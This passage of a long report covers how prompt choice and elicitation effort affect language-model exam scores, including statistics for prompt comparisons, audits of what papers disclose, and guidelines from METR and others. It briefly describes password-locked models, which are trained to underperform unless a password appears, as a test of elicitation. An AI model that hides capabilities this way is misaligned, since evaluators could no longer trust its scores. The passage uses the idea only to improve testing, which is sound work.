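The selection set also has to be big enough to pick out a good prompt. When Hu and Tang enlarged it from 16 to 256 questions, the real gain of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on question sorting rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points. On school mathematics, no version gained more than 3.1 points, whatever the size of the set. Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a new prompt, including one that required the prompt to win on a second set of questions, but these did not improve the final results.

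Scoring on a small held-out set corrects the bias but leaves a lot of uncertainty. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 questions that the search had never used. This removed the average overstatement and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still larger than most gains from tailoring in university courses.

An instructor with only 60 questions can hardly spare half of them. One compromise is to split the questions at random, choose the best prompt on one half, score it on the other, and average the results over many splits. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this and other methods on mathematics and law questions with eleven open models. They report that simply taking the best prompt's score overstates performance by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average.

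Not all of that is luck. Their baseline is a weighted average of all the shortlisted prompts, in which a prompt scoring 40% counts only 1.1 times as much as one scoring 30%, and the best prompt may really be better than this average. The average held-out score over ten splits is a fairer baseline, and compared with it the overstatement was 0.7 to 0.9 points. Because the splits share questions, their scores aren't independent, and a confidence interval that assumes they are will usually be too narrow.

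### How many questions a comparison needs

Evaluators should test both prompts on the same questions, so that a hard exam lowers both scores equally. They then subtract one prompt's score from the other's on each question and calculate the standard error of those differences. Miller calls this a free gain in precision and recommends it whenever two sets of scores cover the same questions.

In such a paired comparison, only the questions on which the outcome changes carry information. If a share *d* of questions change outcome and the true difference is δ, the variance of the differences is *d* − δ². An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level needs about

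$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{d - \delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

questions. For a three-point difference with 15% of questions changing outcome, this is 7.85 × 0.1491 / 0.0009, or about 1,300. Without pairing, if the true accuracies were 65% and 68%, each prompt would need its own set of about 3,900.

A single course rarely has that many questions. The earlier estimate for a 60-question course had a margin of error of about 11 points, so a study of that size can't detect a gain of one or two points.

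Running each question more times can partly make up for having too few questions. In Miller's example of a 198-question test (the size of GPQA Diamond), running each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7.5. Beyond that, each extra run helps less, because more runs don't reduce the variation between questions.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that when researchers compare two models on the same questions, the results usually vary more between runs than between questions. On a test of 164 programming problems, the difference between two typical models had to reach 11 points to be significant. Comparing the models question by question lowered this to 8 points, and adding repeated runs lowered it to between 2 and 4. Two prompts for the same model may well produce more similar results than two models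 do, which would make repeated runs even more useful.

All of these formulas treat the exam's questions as a sample of those it might have contained. This is appropriate for testing whether a prompt helps with thermodynamics in general. If an instructor cares only about one fixed exam, the choice of questions isn't a source of error, and enough repeated runs will show which prompt does better on it.

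### Questions grouped by course

The calculations so far also assume that the questions are independent, but questions from one course share notation, topics and marking rules. If a prompt happens to suit a course, it may gain on many of that course's questions at once. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which for a paired comparison is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{courses}}\Big(\sum_{i \text{ in course}}(D_i-\bar{D})\Big)^2}$$

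*D<sub>i</sub>* is the difference between the two prompts' marks on question *i*, and *D̄* is its average. The formula adds up the deviations from *D̄* within each course before squaring them, so a course adds little to the error if its deviations cancel out and a lot if they all have the same sign.

Accounting for related questions can greatly increase a score's standard error. DROP is a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller grouped the questions by passage, the standard error of Anthropic models' scores was three times what the ordinary formula gave.

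Suppose a collection like EPFL's has 50 courses with about 112 questions each, and two prompts lead to different marks on 15% of the questions. If the differences were independent, the 95% margin of error would be 1.0 points. A correlation of just 0.05 between questions in the same course would multiply that margin by √(1 + 111 × 0.05), raising it to about 2.6 points, so a two-point gain would no longer exceed it.

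Clustering matters most for claims about courses outside the study. A study of three courses provides little evidence about others, however many questions it includes, because it tests the prompt in only three. To test whether a tailoring method works in new courses, the evaluator should hold out whole courses, not just some questions from each.

### The same tuning budget for every model

The winner's curse can also make one model look better than another. If an evaluator tries eight prompts on one model and only one on an equally good model, the first will lead by up to 6.8 points on average in the 100-question example. Testing on held-out questions removes the luck, but the first model keeps the real advantage of having more prompts to choose from unless both models get the same tuning budget.

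Which quantities should be equal is less obvious. Xu and colleagues count tokens and compare results at four budgets, from 500,000 to 6.5 million. Hu and Tang found that runs with the same number of scored answers can do very different amounts of searching. When they limited GEPA to 1,000 scored answers on question sorting, the version with 256 selection questions found three candidate prompts and tried a tenth as many revisions as the version with 16. Evaluators should therefore keep the number of selection questions equal, as well as the total number of tokens or scored answers.

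Searches also differ by chance. As *SPLICE* points out, a fixed random seed doesn't make a search repeatable if the model that proposes the prompts runs on a company's servers and samples its words at random. Running several searches per model would show how much of a difference between models comes from luck in the search.

### Estimating many prompts from a few runs

Testing a hundred prompts on every question costs a hundred times as much as testing one. PromptEval, which Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimates the whole distribution of scores from a small share of those runs. It adapts the Rasch model, which educational testers use to compare students who have answered different questions. The prompts take the place of the students:

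$$P(\text{prompt } p \text{ gets question } q \text{ right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_p-\beta_q)}}$$

θ measures how good the prompt is, and β measures how hard the question is. The method has four steps:

1. Pick pairs of prompts and questions at random, so that every prompt and every question appears about equally often.
2. Run the model on those pairs and mark the answers.
3. Fit θ and β to the marks.
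4. Use them to estimate the missing marks, then calculate a score for each prompt.

Simply averaging each prompt's marks would make the best and worst prompts look much further apart than they are. With 1,600 runs spread over 100 prompts, each prompt would answer only 16 questions, and at 65% accuracy its score would have a standard error of 12 points. PromptEval reduces this error by using the other prompts' results to learn about each question. More elaborate versions also use features of the prompt's text, such as its punctuation, to predict θ.

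Maia Polo and colleagues report quantiles of the scores. They take the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th as what an inexperienced user might get.

Validating PromptEval required complete results for comparison. These came from running 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates and from two existing sets of results from Mizrahi and colleagues. On all three datasets, PromptEval estimated the distribution of scores across prompts better than simple averaging did. For MMLU, it needed about as many runs as two single-prompt evaluations. Its estimate of the median was often accurate after 200 runs per task, but the extremes usually needed more, including the 95th percentile, which matters most for elicitation.

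PromptEval covers only the prompts in its pool, so a narrow pool will give a precise estimate of the wrong distribution. Its advantage over simple averaging also shrank when Maia Polo and colleagues cut the prompts to a fifth of the original number.

The model also has no prompt-by-question term, which is a more basic limit for anyone interested in tailoring. If one prompt has θ = 1 and another has θ = 0.5, their chances of success are 73% and 62% on a question with β = 0, and 27% and 18% on a harder one with β = 2. The gap changes a little, but the first prompt is better on every question. The model can estimate how generic prompts compare, but it can't represent the reversals that tailoring depends on, where one prompt is better on some questions and worse on others.

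The complete MMLU results are more informative about tailoring to a subject. Over the whole test, the templates' scores differed relatively little, but within a subject the best and worst of the 100 templates were typically about 10 points apart. Much of that gap may be luck rather than room for tailoring. An average MMLU subject has about 250 questions. If, for every pair of templates, one was right and the other wrong on 15% of the questions, and no template was truly better, the best and worst of 100 would still be about nine points apart. Maia Polo and colleagues also found no template that was consistently best for a subject across models, with Kendall's *W* at most around 0.25.

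## What published evaluations disclose about their prompts

A reader can judge whether a gain from tailoring is due to luck only if the paper reports how many prompts the researchers tried, how often they ran each one, and which questions they used to choose among the prompts. Published papers rarely give all of this. Audits have found that most papers give some information about their prompting, but half or fewer give the wording. In leading medical journals, about 15% of papers clearly explain how the researchers dealt with randomness.

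### Settings reported in 4,766 full texts

For *Frontier Lag*, the largest of these audits, Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an open index of research, and found 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models or products such as ChatGPT. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts, and kept the 18,574 papers that tested a named model and gave a numerical result. The audit concentrates on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.

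Machine-readable full text was available for 4,766 of these papers, about a quarter. DeepSeek searched them for the date of the test and for the settings that applied to the model:

| Detail | Papers it applied to | Share that stated it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | Papers where it was relevant | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off | 524 papers on reasoning models | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 4,757 papers | 18.4% |
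| Whether the model had tools | Papers on models that can use tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 3,052 papers | 1.2% |

The 71.9% could include papers that named their prompting strategy without printing a prompt. The label "zero-shot", for example, would cover both Martínez's bare bar-exam prompt and the ones with exam context and an answer template, although GPT-4 scored about five points higher with the latter.

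The 5.6% disclosure rate for tools may make reporting look worse than it is. Researchers who typed exam questions into a model without tools may have thought this too obvious to mention, and the audit counts that as non-disclosure. Readers still need to know whether a model had tools, because one that can search the web might find the answers to a published exam.

Temperature is harder to assess. Gringras and Salahshoor describe its reporting as consistent but give no percentage.

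The share of papers that disclosed every setting that applied rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. None of the 705 education papers did so. Education papers also tested the most outdated models of the five fields. The audit compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. The median education paper tested a model 12.6 points behind the best one available at the time, which is the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and the first GPT-4.

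Missing details made even this comparison uncertain. If a paper gave no test date, the audit assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. On that assumption, the median model across all fields was 10.5 points behind the best available. Assuming no delay raised the gap to 14.8 points, and assuming a year lowered it to 3.8. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date and tested a model with a known score, the median gap was 3.5 points.

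The auditors also had to guess which model some papers meant by "ChatGPT", and they assumed GPT-3.5 Turbo when no version was given. They checked 189 such papers whose full text named a specific OpenAI model. That model was more capable than GPT-3.5 Turbo in 119 papers and less capable in none. Correcting these papers did not change the overall median, but a reader of one of those 119 abstracts could easily have made the same mistake.

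### Medical papers read by people

Ko, Heo and colleagues (2025) conducted a smaller audit, *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications*. They searched PubMed for studies published between November 2022 and June 2024 and kept only those in journals ranked in the top tenth of their specialty by impact factor, which left 159 papers. Two human reviewers compared each paper with MI-CLEAR-LLM, a reporting checklist for medical studies of language models.

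All 159 papers that Ko and colleagues reviewed named the model, but only 49.1% gave at least one element of the prompt's exact wording or syntax. The share whose prompts another team could copy and run may be lower.

Only 34.0% of the evaluations reported whether each question had its own chat session. If questions share a session, the earlier questions and answers become part of the prompt for later ones, so a second team could copy every instruction exactly and still run a different test.

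Other omissions make it hard to apply the statistical checks for luck. Of the papers, 46.5% described how the researchers developed their prompts, and 15.7% explained why they chose their wording. Only 13.2% reported whether any test data was used to train the model or develop the prompt. For the rest, a reader can't tell whether the score comes from held-out questions or from questions used to improve the prompt.

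*Insufficient Transparency in Stochasticity Reporting in Large Language Model Studies* (Suh, Yi and colleagues, 2024) had already examined how the same papers dealt with randomness. Only 15.1% documented it clearly, and 134 of the 159 did not report how many times each question was asked. Readers of those 134 papers can't tell whether each question was asked only once, which would be a weakness.

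A third audit, *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), covers 246 radiology papers published up to the end of 2024 and isn't limited to leading journals. Of these papers, 41.1% included full prompts, 32.9% included only examples or parts of prompts, and 26.0% included none. Only 16.7% mentioned temperature or a related setting according to the results table, or 13.8% according to the text.

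The share of papers that reported their full prompts fell from 51.6% of those published before 25 July 2024 to 30.3% of those published later, while the share that reported them partially rose from 25.8% to 40.2%. TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting guideline for medical studies of language models, came out on that date. The fall is poor evidence against the guideline, because researchers had probably finished many of the later papers before it came out.

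### Why the disclosure rates differ

The three audits give quite different figures for what look like the same details:

| | *Frontier Lag* | Ko and colleagues | Suh and colleagues (radiology) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 4,766 full texts, several fields | 159, leading medical journals | 246, radiology |
| Coders | A language model | Two people | Three people |
| Model version | No figure | 96.9% | 27.6% |
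| Date of the test | 18.4% | 50.9% | 35.8% |
| Prompt | 71.9% (strategy) | 49.1% (exact wording) | 41.1% (full text) |

Different definitions probably explain much of the variation. The radiology audit required the exact model version, while the 96.9% in leading medical journals suggests a looser standard that a name like "GPT-4" may have met. For prompts, 74% of the radiology papers gave at least a part or an example, close to the 71.9% that described a strategy. The two measures are not the same, but they show how much a rate can depend on whether the standard is "something about the prompt" or "the whole prompt".

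Disclosure also varies by field. In *Frontier Lag*, 28% of medical papers gave a test date, compared with 5% of coding papers. Excluding medicine, the overall rate is roughly 9%. The gap between 18.4% and 50.9% therefore partly reflects the difference between medicine and other subjects.

Within medicine, the gap is still 28% against 50.9%. Gringras and Salahshoor point to journal quality, since their sample includes preprints and journals of every level. The coding rules may also contribute. Gringras and Salahshoor told DeepSeek not to accept submission, publication or data collection dates as the test date, while Ko and colleagues read supplementary files as well as the papers. No one has coded the same papers under both sets of rules, so it is unclear how much each difference matters.

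Using a language model to code the papers adds uncertainty. Two people independently coded a sample of papers for *Frontier Lag*, but they compared six fields, such as the subject, the main model and the kind of conclusion. None covered prompts, tools or reasoning, so the reported human checks don't directly validate the disclosure rates. *Frontier Lag* cites a 2026 study in which Ko and others had GPT-4o and o1 code checklist items in 159 medical papers, with 86% to 100% accuracy. That result is encouraging, but the study used different models and a different set of items.

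Errors of that size would hardly affect the 71.9%, but they could matter for the 1.2% of papers that disclosed everything. If a paper states five settings and the coder has a 90% chance of finding each, the coder will find all five only 59% of the time. The true rate of complete disclosure could well be twice what the audit found, though that would still be very low.

One of the human checks also failed. The two coders' agreement on which model was a paper's main one had a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, below the planned minimum of 0.80. Under the research plan, Gringras and Salahshoor should then have stopped and revised the procedure. They continued because the check they ran at the time covered only whether the paper named a model at all, and gave 0.90. They disclose this and later tested other ways of choosing the main model. The failure mostly affects the estimates of how outdated the models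 were.

### From one model and prompt to "AI"

Gringras and Salahshoor use an invented case to show how the conditions behind a result can get lost even though nobody misreports it. A team gives a clinical test to GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, with a zero-shot prompt and no tools. The model does badly, and the team concludes in the abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A journalist shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a hospital reads the headline as a finding about the systems it could buy today.

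They estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about AI or language models in general. DeepSeek put only about 42% of abstracts in this category, but comparison with the human labels showed that it missed about a quarter of such conclusions. The correction works like the one for an imperfect medical test. If *q* is the share that the coder flags, *Se* is the share of true cases it catches, and *Sp* is the share of other cases it correctly leaves alone, the true share is

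$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

With *q* = 0.42, *Se* = 0.75 and *Sp* = 0.96, this gives about 54%. The audit's own method, which corrects each paper separately, gives 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 47.3% to 57.9%. The estimate is 50.2% if one human coder's labels are treated as correct and 58.6% if the other's are.

General conclusions seem to be getting more common. In the human-checked sample, the share of papers that drew them rose from 42.4% in 2022–2024 to 59.9% in 2025–2026. Some may be reasonable, since a study of ten leading models supports a general claim much better than a study of one small model does, but the audit counts both the same way.

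Abstracts seldom give readers enough information to make the correction themselves. Among papers on reasoning models, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts specified whether reasoning was on. This is a serious omission for exam results, because switching reasoning off lowered GPT-5's LSAT score by over three points, while changing the prompt's wording barely lowered it.

Leaving out these conditions can also make AI look better than it is. "AI passes the engineering exam" is misleading if the model passed only with hints that students did not have.

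### What developers disclose and promise

Developers also publish test results, and their reporting has problems too. *Frontier Lag* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40. The Transparency Index rates developers' openness in general, so the fall can't be attributed specifically to what they disclose about their prompts.

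Developers of the most advanced models also publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will test for dangerous abilities and respond to the results. Weak prompting has worse consequences in these tests than on an exam because it can make a dangerous model look safe. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

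The scores were low, from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On risk analysis and evaluation, the median was 17%, and a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 39%. In the other three areas, such a company would have scored between 47% and 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can borrow from older industries, while the methods for analysing AI risks may not exist yet.

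These totals cover many subjects besides elicitation, so a company could test its models carefully and still score badly because it has no risk officer or internal audit. The ratings also assess what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do, and companies revise the documents. Many of the commitments are hard to check because they use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate".

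### Missing details and weak prompting

Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that their measures record whether authors described a prompting strategy, not whether the strategy was good. A team may have compared twenty prompts on practice questions and left this out to save space, while another may get credit for disclosure by printing a poor prompt in full. Low disclosure in the audits therefore doesn't establish that researchers test models carelessly or that published scores are too low as a result.

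The audit did not find that papers with negative conclusions about AI tested models further behind the best available, as one might expect if outdated models and poor testing were behind many of the negative findings. The gap was 0.3 points smaller for negative papers than for positive ones, with a 95% interval from 0.8 smaller to 0.2 larger. The audit made no equivalent comparison for the quality of prompts.

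*Frontier Lag* tries to illustrate how much a poor setup could lower a model's score, using a benchmark of real programming problems. It starts from a score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and applies nine downgrades, such as removing tools, to reach 9.9%. But only three of the nine steps are direct measurements, and each of those also switches to an older model. The other six are estimates from related experiments. The calculation multiplies all nine effects as if they were independent, which the paper admits is a simplification, so readers can infer little from the 9.9% about how much any published study's setup lowered its scores.

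Measuring the loss would require rerunning published tests, first with the original model and prompt and then with a better prompt. None of these audits did that. Many of the papers they covered omit the wording of the original prompt, so nobody could rerun those tests from the published text alone.

<!-- For the editor: the brief asks for the rating of developers' elicitation commitments and any 2026 update. The supplied part of Stelling and colleagues gives only overall and area scores, and no update was among the sources, so both are still missing. -->

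## How to report elicitation effort

Several guidelines can help an evaluator document elicitation better than most published papers do. Some cover how to do the elicitation, and others cover what to publish about it. Several deal with dangerous capabilities rather than exams, but an instructor testing a model on a course exam can still use much of the advice. The reporting checklists give little attention to how many prompts someone tried and how long that took, so the instructor has to add those details.

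### Sorting failures before the final score

METR's 2024 guidelines for capability elicitation start from a practical problem. A determined user might spend months improving a model's performance, and an evaluator can't do all that work in advance. METR therefore suggests doing a moderate amount and using the remaining failures to judge what more work would achieve:

1. Give the model suitable tools and instructions, including room to reason.
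2. Run it on a set of practice tasks and find the main causes of failure.
3. Fix what can be fixed, and repeat until no trivial failures remain and the evaluator has dealt with either every major cause or the five biggest.
4. Run the test tasks, which must be different from the practice tasks.
5. Read every test run that fell short of the best possible score, and write down why.

What the evaluator may fix during the test depends on the kind of failure. The exam examples here are invented:

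| Kind of failure | Meaning | Example in an exam | If it appears in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An easy fix would work for almost any task | A bug cuts off the last answer option | Fix it |
| Real | There is no obvious fix | The model chooses the wrong method | Leave it |
| Trade-off | An easy fix here could do harm elsewhere | The model checks every step and runs out of space | Fix it, or treat it as real after a reasonable attempt on the practice tasks |

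A failure caused by missing knowledge can be spurious or real. METR counts it as spurious if adding the same text to every task's prompt would supply the knowledge, and as real if each task needs a different fact or hint. On an exam, a failure from not knowing the course's sign convention would be spurious, but one from not knowing which theorem solves question 14 would be real. This distinction is close to the one between fair help and leakage.

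METR's rule for spurious failures would be a mistake in an exam. If such a failure turns up during the test, the evaluator may count the run as a success. That makes some sense for a dangerous capability, where an underestimate is usually the worse error. But suppose a bug spoils 20 answers in a 300-question exam, and the model normally gets 70% right. It would probably have got 14 of the 20 right, so counting all 20 as correct inflates its score by about two percentage points. It is better to fix the bug and rerun the whole exam with every prompt. Rerunning only the wrong answers would give the model a second chance at those questions, so its score could rise but not fall.

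METR also treats a much higher score on the practice tasks than on the test tasks as a warning sign that the evaluator has fitted the setup to the practice tasks. Another warning sign is very different scores on repeated runs of one task, which may point to an ambiguous question, a crash or a lucky guess. A more demanding check uses a "password-locked" model, which is trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. If the elicitation is good enough, the model should score as well without the password as with it.

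At the end, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. According to a footnote, they only have to vouch that no known approach would predictably produce a large gain. METR doesn't expect them to rule out that another team might try a hundred strategies and find one that works. Ideally, another team then tries to beat the evaluators' score.

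METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three kinds of failure behave as it expected. It calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

### Logs and separate question sets

METR's procedure covers failures in detail but gives less attention to the experiments that come before the final prompt. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, focuses on those experiments. The institute gives its researchers a checklist. They set a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study, and work through the prompting techniques that might help, including chain of thought. They also report what didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat it.

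Reporting the failed attempts also helps readers outside the institute judge a gain. A three-point gain is more impressive if it came from the second prompt tried than if it came from the fortieth.

The institute describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and treats its advice on the craft as provisional. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have. The techniques in that research include tools and groups of cooperating models, so the figure doesn't show how much better wording alone can improve exam scores.

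*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives more detailed instructions. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, consists of nine countries and the European Union. *Best Practice* covers automatically marked tests, including multiple choice, so it applies to exams more directly than METR's guidelines do. Evaluators following it record each change to a prompt or setting, the reason for it, and how the results moved, and they include the settings they tried and discarded.

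The network recommends dividing the questions into three non-overlapping sets, with two to five questions for informal exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score, but adds that the absolute size of each set matters more than the percentages. These proportions suit a large benchmark better than a course exam. With 300 questions, they would leave 60 to 90 for the final score. If two prompts were run once each and led to different marks on 15% of questions, the margin of error on the difference between their scores would be 8 to 10 points, compared with 4.4 points if all 300 questions were held out. An instructor who has old exams should tune on those and keep the whole new exam for the final score.

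### What the reporting checklists cover

An evaluator can follow all this advice and still publish only a score. The reporting standards address this, but they differ on how much of the elicitation evaluators should publish.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what AI developers should disclose about tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. On elicitation, developers should report the exact model version, the safety measures that were active during the test, and the elicitation techniques "in sufficient detail". They should also report the number of runs, the uncertainty of the results, and results under alternative conditions, which would include the score from a second prompt. McCaslin and colleagues stress that their standard rates the reporting and not the test,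 so a developer could get full marks for carefully describing a weak test.

For academic papers, the closest match is VERSIO-AI, the 13-item checklist that Gringras and Salahshoor propose in *Frontier Lag*. It covers the model's exact name, the access dates, reasoning effort, tools, prompting strategy, sampling settings and the number of runs per question. Three items form a minimum that journals could require before they send a paper to reviewers:

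- the exact model version;
- the kind of claim, such as whether the paper is about the best available models or only the one tested;
- whether reasoning was on.

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that reporting these would take about two sentences. The minimum doesn't include the prompt, so a paper could meet it without disclosing any of the prompt's wording. The proposal is also unsettled. The separate specification sets a different minimum, the model version and the test date, and the two have not been reconciled. The September 2026 version is open for comment for 60 days.

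"Prompting strategy" is a vague heading, since prompts that produce quite different scores can all be labelled "zero-shot". The *GUIDE-LLM checklist*, written for behavioural science, has a stricter core item that covers the exact prompts and any system-wide instructions. The checklist also covers whether the model kept earlier exchanges in memory.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers rarely maintain long forms, so their software collects what others have already published about a model and a test and puts it into one standard record. The software accepts records with missing entries but flags the gaps. Of the combinations of model, test and scoring rule it covers, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the result.

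The software can collect only what somebody has published, so if an evaluator tried twenty prompts and published one, the card would show only that one. Ghosh and colleagues' wider framework includes pilot studies and decisions made before the test, but they leave these to other records, such as research plans registered in advance.

Neither STREAM's summary checklist nor VERSIO-AI's item titles mention how many prompts were tried, who wrote them or how many hours the writers spent. This is the main gap for anyone judging a score gain from tailoring.

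### What is binding

None of these documents requires university researchers to report anything, although a journal could require a completed checklist for publication. The closest thing to a legal requirement is in the European Union, and it applies to a small group of companies.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary tool that helps companies that provide general-purpose AI (GPAI) meet their legal obligations under the EU's AI Act. The Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to a limited number of providers of the most advanced models. The chapter defines model elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances a model's capabilities so that evaluators can measure the full range likely to be attainable. It lists repeating a test with stronger and weaker prompts as one way to show that the test is sound. A company can show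 that others can reproduce its results by giving its elicitation techniques to the EU's AI Office securely, without publishing them.

The chapter's Appendix 3.2 covers the standard of effort. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) says that companies that sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. The elicitation must match both what people might do to misuse the model and how the company expects customers to use it. A company can decline to sign but must still comply with the Act. In a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting describe the chapter as "a way of complying" with some of the Act's obligations.

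The US standards agency NIST published a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* in January 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described the draft as preliminary and voluntary, and invited comments until 31 March. In July, the international network was still citing that first draft. NIST calls elicitation "performance optimisation", which would describe most prompt tuning in exam studies quite well.

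| Document | Status | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR's guidelines | Voluntary | Dangerous capabilities, especially working autonomously |
| AI Security Institute's protocol | The institute's own practice, offered to others | Dangerous capabilities |
| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | Voluntary | Chemical and biological capabilities |
| EU code, safety chapter | Voluntary way to meet binding obligations | Large-scale risks from the most advanced models |
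| NIST's draft | Voluntary, preliminary | Automated benchmarks |
| International network's best practice | Voluntary | Automated tests, including multiple choice |
| VERSIO-AI, in *Frontier Lag* | Proposal, open for comment | Academic tests of named models |
| Evaluation Cards, by Ghosh and colleagues | Voluntary | Published test results of all kinds |

### How much effort is enough

The documents differ on how much elicitation effort is enough. METR aims to estimate what a model could do after a plausible amount of extra work. The EU code bases the level of effort on what likely users and misusers could manage. The network asks for the level that suits the test's purpose, which need not be the model's upper limit. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, treats the amount as an open question.

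For an exam, there are three obvious candidates.

**Matching a typical student** suits an instructor who wants to know what will happen if the class uses a chatbot. It is difficult because even the three prompts that surveyed EPFL students were most likely to use gave GPT-4 scores from 55% to 64%. Collecting prompts from actual students and averaging the scores would be more reliable than inventing a prompt.

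**One standard is to match the effort of a motivated user.** The AI Security Institute models malicious users by their skill with elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their access to computing. For students, the equivalent factors are whether they can write a decent prompt, whether they know enough to supply the right notes and notice a bad answer, and whether they can pay for a better model. Any budget for this effort is arbitrary, since nobody can prove that a motivated student would work for two hours and not ten. But it is still useful for the evaluator to state the budget, because a reader who disagrees with it can see which way the score would probably move.

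A claim that a model *can't* pass an exam requires elicitation that **matches the best known method**, because failure under ordinary prompts is weak evidence of inability. "Best known" has to mean something like what METR's footnote describes, because an evaluator can check whether published techniques would help but not whether some undiscovered prompt would.

These answer different questions, so evaluators don't need to choose one for every study. But they shouldn't do the work for one claim and publish another, for example by testing three student prompts and concluding that the model is incapable of thermodynamics. Where time allows, it makes sense to report scores at two or more levels of effort. If the score rises by eight points after one hour of work and by another point after ten, a reader can reasonably guess that the next ten hours would add little. If the score is still climbing,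 the final result probably understates what the model can do.

### Cost, comparability and secrecy

Reporting elicitation effort takes little time, even for evaluators who can't do much elicitation. The most common objection is that tuning takes time and money, but this applies to doing more elicitation rather than to reporting what was done. The network acknowledges that outside evaluators are often short of both, though it leaves open which steps they should put first. "One prompt, written in ten minutes, no others tried" is a complete account of the prompt-writing effort, and readers can see from it that there may be an elicitation gap. The evaluator should keep the log while working, because reconstructing it months later takes much more effort.

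Comparability is a more serious worry. If each model has its own prompt, a difference in scores could come from the people who wrote the prompts rather than from the models. The network partly addresses this by separating how a model produces answers from how evaluators mark them. Evaluators should mark every model the same way. Whether they should also use the same prompts depends on the purpose of the evaluation, because they learn little about what a model can do from a prompt that works badly with it.

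Evaluators can report two setups side by side instead of picking one. Aali and colleagues did this for HELM's medical calculations, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 21.0% with the leaderboard's prompt and 35.3% with its best prompt.

A reader who saw only the 21.0% score would have underestimated the model, and one who saw only 35.3% might have compared it unfairly with models given just the standard prompt. Even with both scores, a reader still couldn't tell how much work went into finding the better prompt without an account of that effort as well as the setup.

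Prompts need to be kept secret mainly when they elicit dangerous capabilities, such as help with a biological weapon. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving such details out of the public report, giving them to an independent third party, and printing a statement from that party. Exam prompts are rarely dangerous, but the exam questions may need protection because future models could train on published questions. The evaluator can publish the prompts with a blank in place of each question and show the questions to an outside examiner.

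### A completed report for an invented exam

Suppose a university wants to know how well a model does on a second-year thermodynamics exam. The exam has 200 multiple-choice questions and 100 with numerical answers, and a program marks them all. The model, the people and the results are invented.

The generic prompt reads:

> Answer the exam question below. Finish with a line that starts with "Answer:" and contains only your answer.

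The prompt tailored to the course puts this text before the same two sentences, and the exam's two-page formula sheet after them:

> This question is from a second-year thermodynamics exam. Count work done on the gas as positive. Give numerical answers to three significant figures, in the units the question asks for. Wrong answers lose no marks.

The rest of the report fits in a table. Margins are 95% margins of error.

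| Line | Entry | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | Model X, version of 14 August 2026, tested 2–5 September; reasoning on, medium effort; default temperature; no tools; new session for each question | Whether the result is out of date, and whether earlier questions could have affected later answers |
| Exact prompts | Printed above, with the formula sheet attached | Whether the wording leaks answers; another team can also run the same test |
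| Number tried | 1 generic and 12 tailored to the course; all 13 attached with their practice scores | How much the best practice score may owe to luck |
| Writers and time | A teaching assistant wrote the 12 in six hours; a colleague wrote the generic prompt in ten minutes, before any testing | Whether a student could have done the same work, and whether the generic prompt was a fair opponent |
| Practice questions | 80 from the 2023 and 2024 exams, none of them in the test; three runs each; generic 76.7%, best tailored 84.2% | Whether the choice of prompt was independent of the final score |
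| Course material | Sign convention and formula sheet, which students also had; no lecture notes or solved problems | Whether the model had more or less help than students |
| Final runs | Five per question for each prompt; score is the mean | Whether one lucky run could explain the result |
| Generic score | 74.4% ± 4.7 | What the model does without tailoring |
| Tailored held-out score | 79.4% ± 4.3; gain 5.0 ± 3.4; standard deviation of the gain per question 0.30 | Whether the gain survived on new questions, and whether the margin is right |
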